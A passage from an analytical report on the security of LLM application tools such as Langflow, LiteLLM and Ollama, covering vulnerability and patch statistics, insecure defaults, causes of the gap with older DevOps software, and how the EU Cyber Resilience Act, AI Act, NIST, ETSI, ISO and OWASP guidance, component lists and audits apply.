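The study has more relevant evidence about how the models' developers handle vulnerabilities in their dependencies. Of the 33 projects that listed their dependencies in a standard file, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. This may often be harmless, because an installer given a range of versions normally takes the newest. But nearly 20% of the entries that required an exact version named a vulnerable one, so anyone who followed them would have installed it.

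Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change that dealt with a vulnerability. Updating didn't seem difficult, since most of these changes raised a version number and the median delay was 11 days after the fixed version came out. The low number of security updates is worrying for anyone who runs this code as a public service, though code published alongside a model isn't necessarily used that way. The researchers give no matching figures for ordinary Python projects, so it's unclear whether other Python software is any better.

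### Counting flaws and timing fixes

Vulnerability counts have a similar problem. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source LLM projects. Logging and LLMOps tools had the highest average, 11.3 per project, while model-serving tools averaged 2.3.

These averages don't show that a monitoring platform is five times as dangerous as an inference engine, because they partly reflect where people were looking for rewards. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 348 came from the bug-bounty platform Huntr. The averages also seem to leave out projects with no recorded flaws, since the researchers started with 567 projects. There is no average for ordinary DevOps tools to compare them with. LibVulnWatch's *Vulnerability Assessment Leaderboard* lists up to 19 previously unreported risks in each of 20 AI libraries, but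 it also has no results for other kinds of library.

Wang and colleagues also checked the versions of 63,243 live services and found that 45.6% had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Ollama, Open WebUI and the app builder Dify made up more than 90% of the vulnerable services, so the 45.6% mostly reflects how slowly the operators of those three products upgrade.

The time developers take to fix a flaw is easier to compare. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers. The median time from report to fixed release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Three well-known flaws in LLM tools took much less:

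| Flaw | Report to fixed release |
|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2024-37032 | About 3 days |
| LangSmith, CVE-2026-25750 (self-hosted version) | 19 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | 37 days |
| Zero Day Initiative median | 96–119 days |

Three publicized cases aren't a fair sample, and such a list can't include flaws that have no fix. For example, SGLang had only incomplete fixes when Oligo published its findings on unsafe messages between server processes. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and some may use all of that time.

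Patch times also depend heavily on how they are measured. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) reports a median of 34 days to create a patch, but it measures the time to a source code change rather than to a release. Langflow's developers merged their fix 11 days after the report, which looks fairly quick by either measure. The incomplete fixes that followed are a better reason to criticize them.

Attackers don't seem to be unusually fast with LLM tools either. For flaws of all kinds that were listed as exploited within 90 days, *SoK* gives a median of two to five days from the CVE record to the listing. The first recorded attempt took about 20 hours for Langflow and less than 36 for LiteLLM, but a first attempt normally comes before a listing.

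A better test would pair each LLM tool with an ordinary one that does a similar job, such as Langflow with a build server or Langfuse with a conventional log server, and install both with default settings. It would also compare the two tools at the same age.

### Older software made the same mistakes

MongoDB, a database first released in 2009, accepted connections from any network by default in some installations until 2017. In January of that year, attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that had no password, then demanded ransoms. Jenkins, a server that builds and tests code, came out in 2005 under the name Hudson and didn't require a login on new installations until 2016. Elasticsearch, a search engine that many companies use for their logs, came out in 2010 and didn't turn on its security features by default until 2022.

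These three projects took between eight and twelve years to make the change. Langflow appeared in 2023 and turned off automatic login in 2026. Its developers were quicker, but they also had the earlier disasters to learn from. Jenkins was once just as open, but knowing that doesn't help an operator choosing software today.

Mature DevOps tools also cause serious security problems. In March, attackers stole LiteLLM's PyPI token through the security scanner Trivy, so better code in LiteLLM itself would not have prevented the theft.

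Reported flaws are rising across all software, not just LLM tools. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) says that most AI-written reports were worthless at first but improved markedly a few months into 2026. A long list of new CVEs for an LLM tool this year may therefore mean only that its code, like that of other software, is being searched more thoroughly.

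Default settings are therefore the best-supported difference, and there is weak evidence of a difference in unpatched dependencies. People have proposed at least six causes, and most explain only part of the difference.

### Tools made for one person's computer

Many LLM tools began as projects that a developer or researcher ran alone. In that setting, a login is a nuisance and network access is harmless, which explains the defaults in Langflow, MLflow and Ollama well.

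The scores for research software seem to support this explanation, since they are a full point below Apache's. But Kalu and colleagues also grouped the projects by who maintains them:

| Who maintains the research software | Median score | Difference from Apache |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| Institutions, such as universities | 2.8 | −1.1 |
| Companies | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Research groups | 3.1 | −0.8 |
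| Communities or foundations | 3.6 | −0.3 |

Research software projects run by foundations score close to Apache, which suggests that how a project is organized matters more than its purpose. If making software for researchers were the main problem, these projects should score about as badly as the others. Foundations may attract projects that were already in good shape, so this doesn't prove that joining one would help. None of the projects are specifically LLM tools, and the scores cover development practices, not default settings.

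Jupyter Notebook is a more useful example for defaults. It is a research tool that exists to run code, and in 2016 its developers made new installations require a secret token. In the Huazhong sample, 14% of Jupyter servers answered without a login, compared with 80% of Ollama servers, although the researchers had to send each tool a different request. Developers can evidently add a login later to a tool that started on researchers' laptops.

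This cause also does not explain much of what went wrong. LiteLLM's gateway, for example, was always a server for many users, yet attackers got in through its login check.

### Release speed and competition

LiteLLM released a new minor version about every eight days between late March 2026 (version 1.82) and late October (version 1.107), a pace that leaves reviewers little time to look at each one. The clearest evidence that speed did harm is that LiteLLM relaxed an approval rule just before the October attack.

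But slow releases are dangerous too, as Langflow's users found when they waited weeks for fixed versions in 2025 and 2026. Being able to publish a safe version within hours is an advantage.

Frequent releases are also a central aim of DevOps. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) explains that companies that adopted DevOps struggled to keep up their security checks at the new pace, and responded with DevSecOps, which builds those checks into every stage of the work. LLM tools need the same checks, and their developers can add them without releasing less often.

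Fast-moving projects can also support users who prefer to stay on an older version. After the Starlette flaw, LiteLLM strengthened its handling of web addresses in three release lines, 1.84, 1.85 and 1.86, so operators could get the protection without accepting every new feature since 1.84. Maintaining several lines takes developers time, but it removes a common reason to postpone security updates.

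Intruder attributes the haste to competition, both among the makers of these tools and among the businesses that install them. This is plausible, but Intruder's only evidence is the insecure defaults, which could equally come from inexperience or a wish to make installation easy. In Kalu and colleagues' results, software maintained by companies scored slightly better than software maintained by individuals, so commercial pressure, whatever its effect on security, didn't make company projects the worst.

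Companies can have a financial reason to leave protection out. Elasticsearch's maker, for example, charged for login features until 2019. But customers can also push companies to improve security. LiteLLM probably made its reforms after the March compromise partly to keep its paying customers. Competition probably makes security depend on what buyers notice, and few buyers look at a tool's default settings before something goes wrong.

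### Too few maintainers

Open-source projects often have too few maintainers. The low scores for projects run by individuals are consistent with that, and so is Ollama's response to Bleeding Llama, when the developers left the researcher to obtain the CVE number.

However, some of the most affected tools have plenty of contributors. The Linux Foundation counts contributors from 5,497 organizations for vLLM, compared with 329 for Jenkins, a much older project. The same page lists 952 active maintainers with the right to approve changes to vLLM, compared with 47 for Jenkins. The 952 is hard to believe, because few projects would trust that many people to approve code, and it may be a count of contributors. Even so, vLLM clearly doesn't depend on a few overworked volunteers.

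A shortage of maintainers is also common outside AI. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* cites an analysis in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored zero on Scorecard's maintenance check, whereas LangChain scored the full ten points. The Linux Foundation gives vLLM a health score of 80 out of 100 and says its security posture, not its staffing, keeps the score from being higher.

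The main shortage may be of people who can review security fixes. By mid-2025, vLLM had 701 code authors, but they had made fewer than six changes each on average, and the project had 2,687 open issues. Most contributors probably added something they needed and then stopped contributing. Someone who adds support for a new graphics chip may not be able to judge whether a network message could be used to run code.

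AI is making this shortage worse for everyone, because it finds flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them. According to *SoK*, most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. OpenSSF hopes AI can also help overworked maintainers analyze and repair flaws. Ma and colleagues' repair tests are a reason for caution, at least for flaws that involve a model.

### Who is responsible for the server?

In many companies, one team develops models and another runs servers, so an LLM tool can end up with neither team maintaining it. At the online shop, a data scientist might install Langflow to demonstrate a chatbot and leave it running when the demonstration becomes the real service. The platform team, which patches the website and reviews its permissions, may not know that the Langflow server exists, while the data scientist may assume that the platform team is looking after it.

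CNCF calls building outside the official platform "shadow LLMOps" and considers it a bigger operational risk than a chatbot that makes things up. It thinks people do this because the platform isn't ready for what they need. It therefore wants platform teams to approve requests quickly, with automatic checks on cost and access limits at the time of the request. It also considers arguments over who owns the whole pipeline unhelpful, because different teams can own different layers as long as someone coordinates them.

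This account is sensible, but it is an opinion without data, and the best supporting evidence is indirect. When Calefato and colleagues searched for advice on securing MLOps, they found no widely accepted definition of MLOps security and only 13 usable sources, 12 of which came from an ordinary web search rather than academic literature. Two teams dividing up the security work in 2024 would therefore have had little agreed guidance on what it included.

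LiteLLM's history also fits the pattern, since its reforms after March covered the closely watched release pipeline but not the experimental Agent Platform.

Unclear ownership can't explain the large number of open servers on home internet connections, where there are no separate teams to disagree about who is responsible. It also doesn't explain the intrusions at Comet and Braintrust, since each company was clearly responsible for its own service. It probably matters most inside medium-sized and large companies, but outside scans can't show who was supposed to look after a server. Companies could learn more by checking their own records to see how many of their exposed LLM tools have a named owner and whether those tools get patched sooner.

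### Advisories that don't mention the model

A security advisory has no standard field to show that an attack passes through an LLM. In theory this could leave developers unaware of a new kind of danger. Ma and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition for the confusion, and their figures differ greatly from those of Wang and colleagues:

| Study | What it counts as involving LLMs | Share of vulnerabilities |
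|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model | 1.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Flaws connected with model files, prompts, generated output or LLM workflows | 18.5% |

The broader count includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialization while loading a model, which an attacker can exploit without the model generating any output. It also includes 13 access-control mistakes, which Wang and colleagues describe as traditional attacks with new importance. One of these, in the monitoring platform Lunary, let a user edit or delete other organizations' prompts. Only 24 of the 529 vulnerabilities, or 4.5%, came from trusting model output.

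A standard label would make research easier and might warn developers who pass a model's output to a database or an interpreter, but it would do little for other developers. A developer who reads in an advisory that an endpoint accepts Python code from strangers knows enough to fix it, even if the advisory doesn't mention an LLM. Poor labelling mostly makes the gap hard to measure and is a weak explanation for why it exists.

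### Which problems would fade with age?

Developers can fix most of these causes without giving up anything their users need. They can require a login, as Jupyter's developers did, and train more people to review security fixes. Companies can decide who patches each server, and the organizations that publish advisories can agree on a label. Ordinary DevOps software has already gone through most of these changes.

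Time alone won't make these tools secure by default, though. MLflow dates from 2018, well before ChatGPT, and still leaves authentication off by default. In the older projects, the maintainers had to decide that safety was worth a less convenient installation, and MongoDB's did so only after many users had lost their data.

Other risks come from what the tools do, such as running users' code, holding provider keys, keeping detailed traces and sharing processors among customers. Sandboxes, keys with narrower permissions and shorter data retention can contain these risks, but the server will still be worth attacking.

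Some ordinary DevOps tools carry similar risks. Jenkins also runs its users' code and often stores the passwords for a company's other systems, and a conventional log server can collect a lot of private text. LLM tools should therefore be compared with the most sensitive DevOps systems, which companies usually keep off the public internet and patch first. An operator who treats Langflow like an ordinary website gives it less protection than a build server would get.

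The model's role has no close equivalent in DevOps. A build server runs commands from a script that someone wrote and could have reviewed, while an LLM application may run code or a query that the model writes only after a customer asks a question. Flaws that come from running model output are rare in the vulnerability databases so far. They could become more common as developers give models more tools, even if developers also get much better at securing logins and applying patches.

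## Which standards and laws apply to these tools?

The main security laws and standards treat LLM application tools either as ordinary software or as parts of an AI system, and most are voluntary. The main exception is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has required makers to report attacks on their products since September 11, 2026. Its requirement for secure default settings doesn't apply until December 11, 2027.

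A company has to follow a voluntary standard only if a law or a contract requires it, or if the company wants to claim that it complies. This is true even of the several voluntary documents that use the word "shall", which can make them look like laws.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that a business supplies commercially in the EU, even if the business is based elsewhere. The Act calls such a business a "manufacturer", even one that makes only software.

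From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess each product's security risks and design the product to deal with them. Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025) reproduces the start of the Act's list of essential requirements. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration. The list also covers access control, protection of stored data, security updates and a machine-readable list of the product's components.

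Langflow's automatic superuser login would be hard to defend under these rules. But the Act doesn't require a login for every tool, and much depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Ollama's developers could argue that an ordinary installation is secure because it accepts connections only from the same computer. That argument would be weaker for a container set up with Ollama's official instructions.

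The Act puts these duties on whoever supplies the software, not on whoever runs it. The online shop only uses Langflow, so the Act would give it a safer product but wouldn't require the shop to install the updates.

#### Reporting attacks

Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The other is an incident that severely affects the product's security. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

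| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

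For example, LiteLLM noticed the malicious release of October 21 shortly before 13:00 UTC that day. The company has paying customers, so it is probably a manufacturer under the Act, at least for what it sells in the EU. Its early warning would have been due by about 13:00 UTC on October 22, its notification by October 24 and its final report by November 24.

These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. The authorities can warn the public if necessary, but LiteLLM's users would still have relied mainly on the company's own announcement. A report may describe a flaw that has no fix yet, so a leak could help other attackers. The national team can therefore delay sharing a report with other countries in exceptional cases, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains.

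The duty to report depends on when the maker learns of an attack, not on the age of the flaw. A maker that knew about an attack before September 11 doesn't have to report it. But a maker that learned in October that attackers were using a flaw from 2024 would have to report that, even for a product it no longer supports. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that makers don't have to search their old products for past attacks. A missing CVE number doesn't postpone a report either, because ENISA asks for the number only if there is one. In a case like Bleeding Llama, which went two months without a number, the maker would have to report the flaw without waiting for one if it had evidence that attackers were using it.

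The Act's other duties generally won't apply to products already on the market in December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them later. How this applies to software that changes every week is one of the harder questions for these tools. On July 27, 2026, the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to refer to it.

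#### Open-source projects

Much LLM application tooling is free, open-source software, and the Act's treatment of it depends mainly on whether someone makes money from it:

| Who | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| A person who contributes code to someone else's project | No duties |
| A developer who publishes a tool without monetizing it | No manufacturer's duties |
| A "steward", an organization that gives lasting support to a free project intended for commercial use | Lighter duties, with reporting from December 11, 2027 |
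| A company that monetizes its open-source tool | A manufacturer's full duties |

Under European Union rules, monetizing software includes charging for it, selling technical support for more than it costs to provide, and using free software as a platform for selling other services. Regular releases and donations from companies don't make a project commercial by themselves.

The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, would probably be a steward. A company that built vLLM into a paid product would be that product's manufacturer and would have to deal with vLLM's flaws in it. Comet's position is less clear because it publishes Opik's code for free but also runs a hosted version for customers, which looks like using free software to sell a service. Comet could argue that the free edition is a separate product that it doesn't monetize. The free edition is probably better understood as part of the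 business, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

#### Hosted services

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a remote service only if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product can't perform one of its functions without the service. If a company sells a program that records traces and sends them to the company's own server for grading, the Act would probably cover both the program and the server. But according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance generally excludes web applications that people use only through a browser.

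Two customers of the same monitoring platform could therefore have different legal protection if one installs the software and the other uses it in a browser. NIS2, a separate EU law on network security, covers cloud services, but normally only those run by medium-sized or larger companies. A small start-up that stores hundreds of customers' provider keys could fall outside both laws.

### When the EU AI Act applies

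The EU AI Act's main security rule, Article 15, applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also include protections against attacks on the model, such as the poisoning of training data.

The application's purpose determines whether Article 15 applies. The shop's refund chatbot would not normally be high-risk. If the shop used the same Langflow server and LiteLLM gateway to rank job applications, the finished system would probably be high-risk, and its provider would have to secure all of it, including the parts made by other companies. The makers of Langflow and LiteLLM would not become subject to Article 15 just because a customer used their tools this way.

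Article 25 places a smaller duty on companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access they will give. This duty doesn't apply to tools they make public under a free and open-source licence, so the provider of a high-risk system may have to assess Langflow without help from its maker.

The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Anyone building such a system should check which date now applies to it.

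### NIST's guidance

In the United States, the main general guide is the *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends practices for preparing an organization, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST presents it as a starting point to adapt, not a checklist.

Version 1.1 dates from 2022. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on December 17, 2025, and planned to finish it by March 31, 2026. Its website, updated on April 13, still listed version 1.1 as the final version. The draft adds a practice for delivering reliable updates, which is relevant to the attacks on LiteLLM's releases.

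The SSDF had more force when US government agencies had to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed certain secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended that government-wide policy on January 23. Vought, the director of the White House budget office, called the policy "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security. Each agency now decides what evidence to request, and may still use the old form for supplier statements or refer to the SSDF.

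The change has some merit for these tools. A general form doesn't show whether a gateway lets users redirect a stored key, and an agency can now ask about this directly. But an agency can also ask for very little, and a small supplier may face different questions from each agency.

#### The AI profile

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) is a profile that extends the SSDF to AI. It covers training models and building them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems, so it gives more guidance to the maker of a monitoring platform than to the engineer who runs one.

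The profile gives each task a high, medium or low priority. It also separates recommendations, which an organization should follow, from considerations, which it should think about. These are some of the points closest to the failures on record:

| Topic | Advice | Priority of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Set defaults that are secure and document them | Medium |
| Exposed secrets | Continuously check development environments for secrets in plain text | High |
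| Acquired models | Scan and test them before use | High |
| Model formats | Consider formats that reduce the risk of malicious content | Low |
| Repeated flaws | Search the software for similar flaws after finding one | Medium |

The advice on repeated flaws would have been useful to Langflow's developers and to the developers who copied vLLM's unsafe message code. Much of the relevant guidance existed before LLM tools became popular. For example, the tasks on secure defaults and repeated flaws both come from the original SSDF.

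Booth and colleagues advise organizations to log and analyze all of a model's inputs and outputs. This helps find attacks, but it also puts more private text in traces, which could increase privacy risk. They acknowledge that the profile covers only cybersecurity and that organizations must manage privacy separately.

#### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft, which was open for comment until January 30, 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first part is the most relevant to these tools.

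The profile was still unfinished in November 2026, when NIST's web page for the project, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". (The page uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI.) Companies can use the draft for ideas, but its wording will probably change.

### The ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards organization, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on December 8, 2025. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it.

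The ETSI standard remains voluntary. Its Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis. A company that follows the standard therefore can't assume that it also complies with the Cyber Resilience Act.

The standard assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain one. The online shop would be both. LiteLLM's position is less clear, because a gateway passes on a model's answers but doesn't produce them. If the maker of a gateway isn't a developer, the standard applies to the gateway only indirectly, through the maker's customers.

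Under the standard, those customers would have to keep an inventory of their AI assets and how those assets connect. They would have to assess the risks of outside components and, if they chose a poorly secured one, explain the choice in writing and add other protection. They would also have to give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and log what users and the system do. The standard recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

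The inventory and the written explanation are probably the most useful of these requirements. They would force the shop to notice that a data scientist had left a Langflow server running, and to explain why it had no login. A company could still write a weak explanation and leave the server open.

### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for how an organization manages risk, not for the security of a particular product. Both are voluntary, though customers often ask suppliers to follow ISO/IEC 27001.

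ISO/IEC 27001, last revised in 2022, covers information security in general. An organization decides which parts of its business to include. LiteLLM, for example, could include its gateway service but not an experimental internal tool. The organization then assesses the risks, chooses measures to deal with them, and compares these measures with a list of 93 controls on subjects such as authentication, suppliers and technical vulnerabilities. It can leave out a control if it gives a reason.

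ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, applies a similar method to AI. Organizations that follow it set policies, assign roles and assess how their AI systems could affect people. One of its controls calls for a record of the tools an AI system uses. That record would help the shop find its Langflow server, but the standard doesn't specify how to configure the server.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP's lists are guides to common risks, and no law requires anyone to follow them. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and supply-chain risks. It also covers careless handling of a model's output, excessive agency and unlimited use of resources. In December 2025 OWASP added a list for agentic applications, in which a model plans steps and uses tools. That list includes misuse of tools, abuse of an agent's identity or privileges, and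 unexpected code execution.

Neither list has a separate entry for a server that lacks a login. OWASP's older list for web applications covers failures of authentication and access control, which have caused many of the problems in LLM tools. A team reviewing Langflow would do better to start with the web list, because with only the LLM list it could spend weeks on prompt injection and miss the automatic superuser login.

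The LLM list's numbering has also changed. Booth and colleagues cite the 2023 edition, in which LLM05 is supply-chain vulnerabilities. In the 2025 edition, LLM05 is improper output handling and supply-chain risks are LLM03, so anyone who looks up NIST's LLM05 reference in the newer list will find the wrong entry.

### Component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. Both can describe models as well as ordinary packages. In CycloneDX, an entry for a model that the shop runs itself could look like this, with the hash shortened:

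```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "refund-assistant",
  "version": "2.1",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Models" },
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41b" }
  ],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "task": "text-generation" }
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "shop:weights-format", "value": "safetensors" }
  ]
}
```

The hash lets the shop check that the model file is the one on the list. The model card can hold further details, such as the training data and known limitations. The shop added the last property itself to record that the weights are in safetensors format, so that the shop can quickly find any models that still use pickle. SPDX 3.0 has a similar section for AI, with fields for a model's type, training and limitations.

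Component lists are most useful after something goes wrong. When LiteLLM's malicious releases came out in March, a company with up-to-date lists could have searched them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. But the Cyber Resilience Act will only require manufacturers to list top-level dependencies, meaning the packages that a product uses directly. In the case that exposed the malware, LiteLLM was a dependency of another dependency, so a list that met only this minimum could have left it out.

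A component list can also go out of date if an operator restarts a container and receives a newer image. Vought tells agencies that want a component list for a cloud service to ask for one that covers the software running in production. Even an accurate list doesn't show that a component is safe, and neither does a provenance record.

### SecMLOps

Academic researchers have proposed a broader approach called SecMLOps, which builds security into every stage of machine-learning operations. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) organizes the approach around people, technology, processes, governance and compliance. The paper defines eight roles, from business stakeholder to SecMLOps engineer, and assigns security responsibilities to each. For example, the DevOps engineer builds security into the release pipeline, and the SecMLOps engineer tests systems and responds to incidents.

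Clear roles could help with servers that nobody is responsible for. However, Zhang and colleagues concentrate on attacks against the model, such as poisoned training data and inputs that cause wrong predictions. Their case study is a system that detects pedestrians, which has little in common with a gateway that stores provider keys. Eight roles may also be too many for a small company, where one engineer might have to fill most of them. Their proposal is a research framework, not a standard, and nobody has to follow it.

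### Would these documents have required a fix?

Four failures from earlier cases make a reasonable test of these standards and laws: a missing login, as in Langflow; a stored key that a user can redirect, as in Langfuse and Opik; a master key that the tool fails to revoke, as in LiteLLM; and a model file that runs code when someone loads it. The table assumes that each document applies to the company concerned.

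| Failure | Would require the fix | Recommends it, or requires something related |
|---|---|---|
| Missing login | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, if the default is unsafe | SSDF recommends secure defaults; ETSI requires a review of access controls |
| Redirected stored key | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, once the maker knows of the flaw | ETSI requires a risk review of new settings; SSDF recommends one during design |
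| Unrevoked secret | ISO/IEC 27001 comes closest, if the company includes the system and the control | NIST's AI profile recommends checking for exposed secrets; ETSI requires an incident plan |
| Unsafe model file | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, if the loader has a known exploitable flaw | NIST's AI profile recommends scanning; ETSI requires developers to publish hashes |

None of these documents legally required a fix at the time of the failures, because the Act's design requirements had not yet taken effect and the standards are voluntary. Other laws may have applied. For instance, EU data protection law already requires companies to secure personal data, so leaving customers' traces on an open server could violate it.

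The Act addresses the missing login most directly, because it explicitly requires secure defaults. A maker could ship the redirected-key flaw without knowing about it, so the Act offers less protection there. ETSI's standard might have helped earlier, because it requires a risk review whenever someone adds or changes a configuration option, such as the base URL. A good reviewer would have asked what happens to the stored key when the URL changes, but the standard can't guarantee that every reviewer would.

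The largest gap in the standards and laws concerns the unrevoked secret. LiteLLM had already found the leaked master key, so NIST's advice to look for exposed secrets would have added little. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control for managing credentials, but the advice to replace a compromised one immediately is in a companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, which contains no requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have covered the key either, because the key belonged to an internal tool, and the Act covers a product and the remote services it needs but not the manufacturer's whole network.

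In its profile, NIST gives scanning model files a high priority but only suggests considering safer formats, as part of a low-priority task. These priorities seem reversed, since scanners can miss malicious pickle files. A company could follow all of the profile's high-priority recommendations and still load pickle files.

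## What do audits, certificates and bug bounties show?

Audits and bug bounties can show that people have found and fixed particular flaws in a tool, while certificates mostly show how its maker manages security. None of them covers everything an attacker can reach. By October 2026 LiteLLM had a code audit and a bug bounty, yet an attacker published malware through its release pipeline after getting an old key to an internal tool.

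| Check | What it covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of a company's controls on one date | A control that fails the next day |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | How the controls worked over a period, usually several months | A change after the period ends |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The system a company uses to manage security risks | A mistake in the product's code |
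| Code audit | Named software at a named version | Stolen credentials, or code that developers add later |
| Bug bounty | Whatever outsiders choose to attack, within the rules | Flaws that earn no reward |

### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as how the company approves software changes or removes former employees' access. The company chooses which of its systems and which categories of controls the report covers. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. For example, the compliance start-up Delve lists a Type 2 report on its own business that covers security, availability and confidentiality. A customer who sends personal details to a monitoring platform should check whether the platform's report includes privacy and whether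 it covers the servers that store traces and provider keys.

An accurate audit report can also go out of date. LiteLLM relaxed its rule for approving releases in the same week that the attacker exploited the change. A Type 2 report on the months up to September could have described the stricter rule accurately and still misled customers by October 21.

A certificate's value also depends on how carefully the auditors checked the company. LiteLLM had obtained two security certifications through Delve. Shortly after the March compromise, LiteLLM said it would stop working with Delve, according to Digital Today, which cites TechCrunch. Delve was accused of generating fake compliance data and using auditors who approved reports without real scrutiny. Its founder denied the allegations and offered all customers free retesting and new audits. The allegations are about Delve's business in general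 and don't prove that LiteLLM's certificates were false.

LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would switch to Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and choose its own auditor, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* confirms that LiteLLM was renewing its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate and looking for independent auditors. The company has since announced the new SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Choosing its own auditor was sensible, because when the firm that prepares a company's evidence also picks the auditor, neither the firm nor the auditor has much reason to look for problems.

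Delve's advertising suggests that some buyers want a certificate quickly and want it to help them win sales. Delve's *Lovable* describes a customer that became "fully SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliant in under 20 days", using less than 20 hours of its team's time. Twenty days may be long enough to write policies and change settings, but not to show that the controls keep working for several months. Delve's *AI agents that run compliance for you* promotes the company's reports as a way to win large customers. A start-up that needs a certificate to close a sale may pick the fastest supplier.

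Even a strict auditor might not have prevented the March compromise. A good one could have asked why a vulnerability scanner was able to read the PyPI publishing token, but SOC 2's criteria are general and don't include that question.

### What auditors found in safetensors and Gradio

Code audits are easier to judge because the auditors usually publish their findings and name the code they examined. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI ordered an audit of safetensors in 2023, before making it their default format for models. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent five days examining one version of the code, which they identified by its commit hash. They reported ten problems and rated three as medium severity and none as high (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*).

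The most notable problem was that the library accepted files with extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could make a file that one program read as a safetensors model and another read as a different model in the format of Keras, a machine-learning library. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject the extra data.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems, but not every fix removed the danger. The tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, so someone who clicks through is still at risk. The tenth problem was that the library allowed empty tensors. The developers reversed their fix because it would have made the library reject models with empty tensors, which PyTorch produces.

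The sponsors announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That title goes too far, although the sponsors acknowledge in the announcement that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. Dahlgren and colleagues warn that their list isn't comprehensive, and they rated the library's handling of untrusted data as weak at the time. But the audit was a good reason to switch, because the alternative, pickle, was less safe.

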